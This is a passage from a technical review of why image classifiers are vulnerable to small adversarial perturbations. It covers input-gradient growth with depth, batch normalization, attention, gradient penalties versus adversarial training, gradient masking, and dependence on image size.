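The scaling also keeps inputs from becoming alike as they pass through the network. Hayou and colleagues derive an equation for the limit of many scaled blocks. Solving it with He variances and no biases shows that two perpendicular inputs end up about 75° apart. A scaled residual network of any depth therefore brings inputs together about as much as a single plain layer does. Without the scaling, all inputs eventually become alike as depth increases, as they do in plain networks.

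Gradient growth also depends on the activation function. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) found that the squared gradient grows exponentially with depth L for ReLU, but only as the exponential of √L for tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1. They concluded that He initialization cannot be optimal for residual networks, because the best weight variance depends on depth. In their MNIST experiments, the performance of trained ReLU networks depended more on how far the untrained network separated two inputs than on how fast its gradients grew. Their networks had no convolutions or batch normalization.

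A network's steepest response to input changes can also be far stronger than its average gradient. *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning* (2018) examined the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs in He-initialized residual networks. Most of the matrix's singular values, which measure the response in different input directions, can be close to zero while others are extremely large.

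### Batch normalization

Batch normalization takes the sum each neuron computes, subtracts the sum's mean over a batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation. After training, the network uses stored values of the mean and standard deviation.

In a plain or residual network, the output grows along with the gradient. Batch normalization fixes the size of the output, but the gradient still grows. To see why, suppose that the normalized sums have a standard normal distribution. The ReLU blocks half of the neurons, which halves the squared gradient. The mean square of the ReLU outputs is also 1/2, but part of this comes from a positive mean that all inputs share. Only ½(1 − 1/π) ≈ 0.34 is variance between inputs. The next normalization removes the shared part and divides by the standard deviation of the rest, so each layer multiplies the squared gradient by

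0.5/0.34 ≈ π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, derive this rate for large batches in wide, fully connected ReLU networks without residual connections. Smaller batches give faster growth. Changing the weight variance does not slow the growth, because the normalization cancels its effect. Under their assumptions, the growth occurs for every non-constant activation function and is slowest when the function is linear.

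The table compares four wide networks with 50 layers or blocks. The first three have He-scaled weights.

| Network | Growth of gradient length | Growth of typical output | Typical first-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | none | none | ‖x‖₂/√d |
| Residual, unscaled | 34 million times | 34 million times | ‖x‖₂/√d |
| Residual, scaled by 1/√L | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | ‖x‖₂/√d |
| Batch-normalized, no residual connections | 14,000 times | none | about 14,000 times shorter |

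Architecture therefore affects an untrained network's sensitivity as well as the scale of its logits. Very deep plain networks make different inputs more alike. In deep batch-normalized networks, the representations of two nearly identical inputs instead drift apart from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated, so a tiny change to the input can flip the output's sign.

Yang and colleagues also found that gradient sizes varied much less between layers after a single training step. The rate at initialization is therefore a poor guide to a trained network.

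Combining batch normalization with residual connections slows the growth considerably. Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much He-initialized networks amplify small random noise relative to the differences between inputs. The amplification grew exponentially over 200 layers with batch normalization alone, but only as a power of depth over 500 two-layer blocks when residual connections were added.

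This is because each block adds its output to the sum of all earlier ones. The l-th block supplies only about 1/(l + 1) of the total variance, so it multiplies the amplification by roughly √(1 + η/(l + 1)), where η depends on the block's design. Over many blocks, the amplification grows roughly as l^(η/2). With η = 1, for example, 50 blocks amplify the noise about fivefold. The usual combination in image classifiers therefore avoids the explosion in the last row of the table.

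### Batch normalization in trained networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared trained networks with and without batch normalization. The table shows some of their results under multi-step ℓ∞ attacks, whose budget differs between datasets. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
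|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0% → 97.9% | 67% → 23% |
| SVHN, 8-layer convolutional | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer convolutional | 87.9% → 88.7% | 53% → 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer residual | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20% → 15% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer convolutional (top five guesses) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 33% → 22% |

The residual network "without" batch normalization still had one batch normalization layer. The attacks were fairly simple, and the paper does not present them as a full security evaluation. But gradients that mislead the attacker do not seem to explain the difference, because on ImageNet, adversarial images made for one network and tried on another also did more damage to normalized networks than to unnormalized ones.

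Galloway and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the exploding gradients that Yang and colleagues described. But exploding gradients do not explain the MNIST result, where a single normalized layer caused a drop of 44 percentage points, because at the rate for initialization one layer lengthens the gradient by only about 21%. Batch normalization must therefore also affect what the network learns or how it processes attacked images. Galloway and colleagues suggest that it discards information about the distances between inputs. They also argue that it confounded the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on input dimension, because the trained networks there used it.

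Another explanation, from *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), is that attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so the stored means and standard deviations do not suit them. The paper cites work by Xie and colleagues, who trained on both kinds of image with separate normalization layers for each and achieved high accuracy on clean images. This supports the idea that the statistics differ, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability this difference causes.

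### Layer normalization and attention

Layer normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of a layer's values for a single input rather than across a batch. In a wide random layer, the weighted sums for one input already average about zero, so layer normalization mainly divides them by a common number. This rescales the output and the gradient by almost the same factor. Layer normalization before the ReLU in a plain network should therefore not cause the exponential growth that batch normalization does.

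Layer normalization is a standard part of transformers, which process an input as a sequence of n vectors called tokens. In language models, tokens represent pieces of text. In vision transformers, they represent patches of an image, so a larger image gives more tokens. Self-attention lets the tokens exchange information by computing

output_i = Σ_j P_ij V x_j,

where V is a weight matrix. The attention weights P_ij are positive, sum to one over j and depend on how well tokens i and j match.

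The path count does not apply to attention, because the attention weights depend on the input. If one treats them as fixed, attention multiplies the mean squared gradient of an output coordinate by Σ_j P_ij². This sum is 1/n if attention spreads evenly over all n tokens, as in average pooling over n values, and 1 if it falls on a single token, which gives no reduction. A transformer also has a residual connection around each attention layer, which passes every token on with weight 1. No theorem seems to combine these effects into an input-gradient size for untrained vision transformers.

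The existing theory mostly concerns Lipschitz constants rather than typical gradients. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if tokens can be arbitrarily long. Normalization limits their length in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for tokens of length at most R, the constant is at most

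√3 ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where A is the matrix that determines how well two tokens match and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows as √n, and Castin and colleagues show that some inputs reach this rate at realistic sequence lengths. For instance, if all n tokens give nearly all their attention to the same token, moving that token shifts all n outputs equally, and the combined ℓ2 change is √n times the change in one output.

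Typical inputs are less extreme. Castin and colleagues measured the steepest local response of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on text passages of up to 100 tokens. This response grew approximately as n^(1/4) in trained BERT models and in a randomly initialized GPT-2. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the magnitude of the token vectors varied with passage length. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of patches. This would double the worst-case bound, but a response that grows as n^(1/4) would increase by only 41%.

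These rates are not directly comparable with the √d growth in the 2019 theorems. They describe the combined ℓ2 change in all the outputs of one layer, whereas the theorems concern a single logit, whose gradient has an ℓ2 norm that does not grow with d. When one token shifts n outputs equally, the combined change is √n times the change in each output, but a classifier that uses only one of those outputs is not affected by this factor.

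Recent work on vision transformers mostly concerns training or trained models. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analysed how training on attacked images changes attention weights that are initially normally distributed. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the effects of attacks involved few neurons in the first three layers but spread widely in the middle ones. Residual connections kept the signals for clean and attacked images more similar, even in later layers, which suggests that they preserve some of the original input. This result does not establish whether dividing an image into more patches makes a trained transformer easier to attack.

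## Gradient norm as a predictor of vulnerability in trained CIFAR-10 networks

Training breaks the assumptions behind the theorems on random networks, because the weights come to depend on the data and on one another. The first-order rule doesn't need those assumptions and holds for small enough attacks on any differentiable network. It is less clear whether realistic attacks on a trained network are small enough for the gradient at an image to describe the loss around it.

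Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether gradient norm predicts vulnerability in networks whose loss gradients they had shrunk to different degrees. They shrank the gradients either by penalizing them directly or by training on attacked images, two methods that are equivalent to first order.

### Training on attacked images as a gradient penalty

Suppose that training uses each image x together with an attacked copy x + δ, and minimizes the average of the two losses:

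½ [L(x) + L(x + δ)].

If δ is the best one-step attack of size ε, the first-order rule gives L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\_\*, where ‖·‖\_\* is the dual of the attack norm. The average then becomes

L(x) + (ε/2) ‖∇L(x)‖\_\*.

By Proposition 3 of the 2019 paper, for small ε, training on one-step attacks amounts to penalizing the dual norm of the loss gradient with weight ε/2. Training on the attacked copies alone would double the weight to ε. The penalty uses the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks.

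The largest term that the proposition leaves out is ¼ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This term grows as ε², so the equivalence becomes less accurate as the attack gets larger.

Training programs usually treat the perturbation δ as fixed when computing weight updates, although δ depends on the weights. For a one-step ℓ∞ attack, ignoring this dependence makes no difference, because each coordinate of δ is either ε or −ε, and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips its sign. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks with a version that accounts for the dependence and found no significant difference.

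Gradient penalties predate research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Drucker and LeCun proposed one called double backpropagation in 1991, hoping that a network less sensitive to small input changes would classify new data better. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same idea with the cross-entropy loss as a defence against attacks. Their penalty is the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, whereas Proposition 3 gives the norm itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate double backpropagation with training on ℓ2 attacks, but the two are only roughly equivalent, because squaring gives more weight to the images with the largest gradients.

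Proposition 3 compares two training objectives at the same weights, so it doesn't show what kind of network either objective produces. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) address that question for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close variant of adversarial training with a penalty on large weights. As the training set and the width grow and both ε and the weight penalty shrink at matching rates, the best solutions approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among such classifiers, the limit minimizes a weighted sum of the network's complexity and the average dual norm of its output gradient. Even a vanishingly small attack budget therefore affects which of several equally accurate classifiers is optimal. The theorem describes the optimum, which gradient descent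 may not find.

### Six ways of training the same network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of a single design on CIFAR-10. Each network had six convolutional layers with 64 channels, five of which halved the image's height and width by strides, and a final fully connected layer. Batch normalization and a ReLU followed every convolution. The researchers used six training methods, each at a range of strengths:

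- an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient
- an ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient
- training on one-step ℓ∞ attacks
- training on one-step ℓ2 attacks
- PGD training with seven steps per attack and random starting points
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which is the average squared ℓ2 distance between the logit gradients of every pair of classes

They then attacked all the networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. This moves each coordinate by about 0.025 standard deviations. People cannot see such a change, but to first order it would flip the sign of 73% of outputs in an untrained ReLU network with one output.

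Vulnerability rose with the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. The points for all the training methods fell close to a single curve, so this norm was nearly enough to predict a network's vulnerability, however it had been trained.

At equal ε, the ℓ1 gradient penalty and one-step ℓ∞ adversarial training produced nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerabilities and accuracies, as Proposition 3 predicts. So did the ℓ2 penalty and one-step ℓ2 adversarial training. Multiplying the ℓ∞ values of ε by √d ≈ 55, which keeps the change per pixel the same, also made the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves nearly coincide.

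PGD training, the one-step methods and the two loss-gradient penalties gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This suggests that curvature mattered little at this attack size, since PGD uses several steps and can follow a curved loss. The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a worse trade-off at high strengths. It weights all pairs of classes equally, whereas the loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. A loss-gradient penalty therefore acts mainly on images near a decision boundary, and on the classes that boundary separates.

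The result also held for attacks other than PGD. The researchers tested ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty using one-step attacks, iterative ℓ2 attacks and DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.). The measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks but always rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

The correlation is more convincing because it holds across different regularization methods. Varying only the strength of one method would have given weak evidence, since stronger regularization changes many properties of a network at once. However, all the networks had the same architecture, data and loss, and all used batch normalization, so the experiment does not show that gradient norms can rank networks of different designs.

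Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient stayed proportional, whichever method they used. They concluded that protecting a network against one attack norm also protects it against others. One would expect proportional norms if the gradient's coordinates were uncorrelated and similar in size, as they are at initialization.

The proportionality between the gradient's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms does not seem to hold in general. Lunk and colleagues measured the gradient's Hoyer sparsity, which rises as the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm falls. Sparsity increased when networks were trained on larger ℓ∞ attacks, but not when they were trained on ℓ2 attacks. Strong ℓ∞ training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, so the two norms no longer fall in proportion.

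### Steeper slopes next to the data

The loss near an image can rise faster than the gradient at that image predicts. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in the loss under attack by the attack size ε. The result, the average slope of the loss between an image and its attacked version, was about twice the gradient norm at the image. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range, less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

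Some of this steepening comes from the cross-entropy loss and would occur even if the logits were linear in the input. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct logit minus the wrong one. If an attack reduces m from 3 to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to m grows from 0.05 to 0.27 in absolute value. The loss rises by 0.26, nearly three times the 0.09 that the initial slope predicts. Training makes such underestimates more common because it gives most images a large m.

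Underestimating the damage by a factor of two does not change the ranking of networks if the factor is about the same for all of them. In the experiment on enlarged images, the gradient norm remained a stable indicator throughout training of how much perturbations raised the loss. The loss is steeper around the images than at them, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest this may explain why PGD training often works better in practice than one-step training, since PGD also reduces gradients away from the original image.

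### Small gradients that hide vulnerability

A network can also have a small or useless gradient without being robust, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round the pixel values before the network processes them. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the first-order rule predicts no vulnerability. An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual when computing the output but using 1 as the derivative of the rounding step when computing the gradient.

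In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this and related techniques to attack nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training, which was not among the seven, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that the successful attacks worked by substituting differentiable approximations, so explaining the vulnerability of differentiable networks remains essential. This is reasonable, but it implies that the measured gradient of a masked network doesn't predict its vulnerability. Their additional attacks don't settle whether masking affected their own networks, because those attacks all follow gradients. The one-step-trained networks are better evidence, because they withstood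 PGD as well as the PGD-trained ones did, even though one-step training is a known cause of masking.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. One-step attacks may outperform iterative ones, or attacks without access to the network may outperform those with full access. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget may fail to reach 100% success.

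Very confident networks can mask their gradients without any special defence, as in the classifier whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled. To avoid this problem, they proposed a different loss for attackers to maximize. For a correctly classified image it equals

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in descending order. A common factor in the logits cancels out. Their AutoAttack combines PGD on this loss and on cross-entropy with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, it lowered the estimated robust accuracy of 13 by more than ten percentage points.

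Ordinary training can produce the same problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in attacks on trained two-class classifiers of voting data, which often gave one class a probability of one. Croce and Hein's original loss needs at least three classes, but a modified version avoided the problem.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives another example, using loss gradients measured on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, withstood ten-step PGD on 0.25% of them. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had stopped PGD without making the network robust on those images.

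### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

The same measurements give a rough test of whether gradient norms can rank networks of different designs. The Swin networks in the table are vision transformers. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (1.6% of the pixel range), about three times the budget in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

| Network | Training | Average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
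|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 3,013 | 76.4% | 0% |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 3,892 | 84.8% | 0% |
| Swin-L | ordinary | 2,408 | 86.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 57 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 37 | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 34 | 78.5% | 59.6% |

In the adversarially trained networks, the attack lowered accuracy by 29, 21 and 19 percentage points, nearly in proportion to their gradient norms. With only three networks, this could be a coincidence. The average norm also partly reflects ordinary errors. In an adversarially trained Swin network, the images with the largest gradients were mostly ones it misclassified even without an attack.

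Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B network with an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient, using only unperturbed images. They considered earlier gradient penalties uncompetitive with adversarial training on ImageNet, although Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, had reported competitive results and no sign of masking. Finlay estimated the penalty from differences in the loss between nearby points, which avoids the heavy computation of a second differentiation, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used double backpropagation. They weighted the penalty, relative to the ordinary loss, at 1.5 times the value that the first-order rule gives for training only on attacked images.

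| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step PGD, budget 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty took about 63% as much computing time per batch as PGD training. Its disadvantage grew from 0.4 percentage points at the smallest attack to 4.5 at the largest, as expected if the first-order rule is accurate for small attacks and gradually becomes less accurate for larger ones.

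Gradient masking does not seem to explain the penalty's success. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, doubling the number of steps in its other attacks made almost no difference, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Adversarial images made for the PGD-trained network also lowered the penalized network's accuracy less than images made for the penalized network itself.

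Gradient norm alone does not determine vulnerability. The loss gradients of the two robust networks had the same average ℓ2 norm, 0.31, yet their accuracies under the largest attack differed by 4.5 points. The gradient norm grew along the attack direction in both networks, but it grew faster in the one trained with the penalty. The penalty controls the gradient norm only at the training images, while PGD training also controls it at nearby points.

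The direction of the gradient matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align its logit gradients with the edges in each image, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The network reached 35% accuracy under the 4/255 attack.

### Where the equivalence fails

Training on one-step attacks can collapse at budgets this large, even though Proposition 3 equates it with a gradient penalty. A Swin network trained this way at one point had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse.

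In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked such a collapse in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The training budget was 8/255, six times the attack size in the 2019 experiment. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the network continued to withstand the one-step attack. The cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 before the collapse to zero afterwards. If the loss had been linear over the attack budget, the two perturbations would still have pointed in the same direction.

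After the collapse, a low training loss on one-step attacks was no longer evidence of a low loss on stronger attacks. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of earlier weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by about 70%.

How well gradient penalties work also depends on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, then applied either the penalty or PGD training. With the penalty, the ReLU network reached 17% clean accuracy and 7% accuracy under attack, compared with about 60% and 30% for the smooth versions. With PGD training, all three networks reached about 60% and 32%.

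They attribute the failure to jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. Between jumps, the input gradient of a logit does not depend on how close a neuron is to switching on or off, so the derivative of the penalty contains no information about how near a jump is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained ReLU networks with gradient penalties, but those networks were much smaller and only had to resist attacks of 0.5%.

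On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty gave an 18-layer residual network 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 42.1% from PGD training in the same study. But the PGD baseline was low. Pan reached 50.5% with a network of similar size by training on one-step attacks, penalizing differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, and resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped.

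## Whether the growth with input dimension survives training on enlarged images

The experiments that linked gradient norm to vulnerability on CIFAR-10 used a single network design and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Testing whether vulnerability still grows as √d after training requires images of several sizes that are equally hard to classify. Researchers can make these by copying each pixel of a small image into a block of identical pixels, which adds input coordinates without adding information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and found that the growth survives ordinary training but disappears under strong enough training on attacked images. Other researchers who enlarged images concluded that size does not matter, or attributed the effect to the data. The groups disagree partly because they measured the perturbation differently.

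### Fixed change per pixel or fixed total change

At a fixed change per pixel, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation doubles when an image's height and width double. An experimenter who keeps the total ℓ2 length fixed therefore allows only half as much change per pixel on the larger image. The same result can look like rising vulnerability by one measure and no change by the other:

| Total ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, as d grows | Change needed per pixel |
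|---|---|
| grows as √d | stays constant |
| stays constant | shrinks as 1/√d |
| shrinks | shrinks faster than 1/√d |

Untrained ReLU networks follow the middle row. Their typical first-order distance is ‖x‖₂/√d, which does not change with image size if the pixel statistics stay the same.

A network could in principle reach the top row on enlarged images. Suppose every pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels. The network could average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small images. Each derivative would then be 1/b² as large as it was for the small image, but there would be b² times as many derivatives, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient would not change.

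The ℓ1 norm can grow while the network's response to whole blocks stays the same only if some pixels in the same block have derivatives of opposite sign. In a block of four pixels, for example, derivatives of 0.25 each add up to 1, and so do derivatives of 1.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.75. The network responds identically in both cases when the whole block gets brighter, but an ℓ∞ attacker, who can choose a sign for each pixel, gains four times as much in the second case. No enlarged image contains differences within a block, so ordinary training does little to reduce the network's response to them.

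### CIFAR-10 at four sizes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images at their original size of 32 pixels a side and enlarged to 64, 128 and 256. The input dimension d thus ranged from 3,072 to 196,608, and √d grew eightfold. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, including no PGD training.

The networks had eight convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by a fully connected output layer. They had the same number of parameters at every image size. The researchers used dilation, which spreads out the pixels that each kernel reads, so that the kernels covered similar parts of the picture at every size. Neighbouring kernel weights were one pixel apart at the smallest size and two, four and eight pixels apart at the larger sizes.

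They attacked the networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range at every image size, so the limit on the change per pixel stayed fixed. To first order, such an attack on an untrained, fully connected ReLU network with one output would flip the output's sign in 14% of cases for images 32 pixels a side, and in 84% for images 256 pixels a side.

After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy was the same at every size, so the larger images were not harder to classify. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability stayed the same up to 128 pixels per side and became slightly less steep at 256.

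At each image size, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient were proportional to each other across networks. If the gradient's coordinates behaved as they do at initialization, the ratio of the two norms would grow as √d. The measured ratio did not simply follow √d, so the gradients of trained networks do not spread over the pixels quite as the random-weight theory describes.

The networks' layers also limit how far the result extends. These networks downsampled images with max pooling and ended with global max pooling. Many image classifiers end with global average pooling, which by the 2019 pooling theorem should stop the ℓ1 norm from growing with image size at initialization. The experiment doesn't show whether training would introduce that growth in such classifiers. All the networks used batch normalization, which Galloway and colleagues consider a confounder here.

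### Stronger training against attacks removes the growth

As PGD training got stronger, the gradient norm and the vulnerability rose less steeply with √d, and eventually they stopped depending on it. Accuracy hardly fell until roughly the point where this dependence was almost gone, at a training attack of about 0.0005 standard deviations per coordinate, or 0.01% of the pixel range.

Plotting accuracy against vulnerability gave nearly the same curve for every image size. Networks for large images could become much more vulnerable if training did not prevent it, but with enough PGD training, a network for 256-pixel images reached the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability as one for the original images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that PGD training in effect recovers the original image size.

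The block example suggests that training on attacked images encourages a network to average away differences between pixels in the same block. Clean enlarged images lack these differences, but an attack introduces them by changing pixels in the same block by different amounts. Averaging them away helps the network classify the attacked images correctly.

Trained networks with many inputs therefore need not show √d growth. These networks showed it when the training procedure did nothing to prevent it. However, the images were artificially enlarged, so an ideal solution could discard most of the input. High-resolution photographs have no such solution, because neighbouring pixels differ and some of the differences help to identify the object.

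### Photographs instead of copied pixels

To test larger images with real detail, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled a dataset called Mini-ImageNet. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones and cropped or resized the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, which gave about 80,000 colour images. They then shrank these images to the smaller sizes and repeated the experiment.

Vulnerability depended on input dimension in essentially the same way as it had with the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. But the accuracy–vulnerability curves no longer coincided. At higher resolutions, PGD training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness than on shrunken versions of the same photographs.

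Shrinking every image before classifying it would also limit the growth with d, but it throws away detail. The Mini-ImageNet result indicates that a network trained against attacks can use some of that detail without becoming more vulnerable. This is consistent with the researchers' view that sharper images should, if anything, make robust classification easier. However, the dataset has only 12 broad classes, and finer distinctions might depend more on small details that an attacker can easily change.

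### Gradients on training images and on test images

The √d growth appeared on test images but not on training images. After about 50 epochs of non-PGD training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient kept falling on the training set and became independent of image size. On the test set, it kept rising and scaled as √d. PGD training reduced the gradients on both sets, but they remained much larger on the test set.

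Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at random initialization. They relate this to a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness learned through PGD training carries over poorly to new images and may require more data.

The network's confidence could explain part of the gap. High confidence in the correct class shrinks the loss gradient on training images, even if the logit gradients don't shrink. The loss gradient is not reduced in this way on test images that the network confidently misclassifies.

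If networks for all image sizes were equally confident, their loss gradients would be small but would still scale with √d. For the training gradients to be independent of d, either the logit gradients must be smaller at the training images or the networks for larger images must be more confident. Comparing first-order distances on the two sets would separate these explanations, because rescaling the logits does not change those distances. The loss-gradient norms alone do not show how much more robust the networks are on their training images.

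### What longer training adds

Training time also affected vulnerability. On the 256-pixel CIFAR-10 images, with little or no PGD training, the average test cross-entropy began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, although the error rate kept falling. The loss gradients and the vulnerability rose with the cross-entropy.

Growing logits would explain why the loss rises while accuracy improves, because they make the remaining mistakes more confident, which increases the loss on them. They would not explain the rise in vulnerability, since multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change any decision. The attack succeeded on a growing share of test images, which suggests that later training also moved the decision boundary closer to many of them.

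Stopping training at the epochs with the lowest test loss made the networks considerably less vulnerable but slightly less accurate. The researchers write that gaining the last few points of accuracy requires a considerable increase in gradient size. They chose the stopping epochs on the same test images they used for evaluation, which probably makes early stopping look slightly better than it is. Early stopping reduced vulnerability at a given image size, but this does not show that it changes the rate of growth with image size.

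### When the output grows as fast as the attack

Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear explanation is also relevant to trained networks. As an image is enlarged, its own contribution to the output can grow as fast as that of the attacker's perturbation.

This is a natural expectation for a classifier that has learned a sensible pattern. Every pixel in the stroke of a handwritten digit provides some evidence, and a sharper image has more such pixels, so an attacker has more evidence to overcome.

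Their experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s supports the objection. The total ℓ2 lengths they reported correspond to a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 for 28 by 28 pixel images and 0.155 for 200 by 200 pixel images, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fifty-fold increase in d lowered the tolerated change per pixel by only 6%, whereas the random-weight rate would have lowered it by a factor of seven. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate on clean images, so the one trained on larger images did not sacrifice accuracy for robustness.

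Two features of the experiment favoured this outcome. The researchers enlarged the digits by interpolation and then added independent random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel of both the original and the enlarged images. The noise creates differences between neighbouring pixels that carry no information about the digit, so a classifier that responds to them makes more mistakes in training. The researchers also used strong regularization, which penalizes large weights. Tanay and Griffin show that with weak regularization, a linear classifier can overfit and become much more vulnerable to adversarial examples even as its error rate falls.

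Their result therefore resembles that of the PGD-trained networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where training also discouraged needless sensitivity, and vulnerability stopped growing with input dimension. It doesn't contradict the √d growth in convolutional networks trained without noisy images or strong regularization.

### Enlarged digits and the spread of the data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that apply to every classifier, however it was trained. They considered images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which form a d-dimensional cube. When d is large, almost every point in the cube is close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. So if a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, most points in that class's region must be close to the region's boundary.

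For an image drawn at random from such a class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that some perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε changes its label, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the maximum of the class's probability density. This version corrects a misprint in the exponent of the published theorem. If the images of the class are spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of them at any d. A constant length corresponds to a change per pixel that shrinks as 1/√d, so the theorem gives the same rate as random weights do, but for a different reason.

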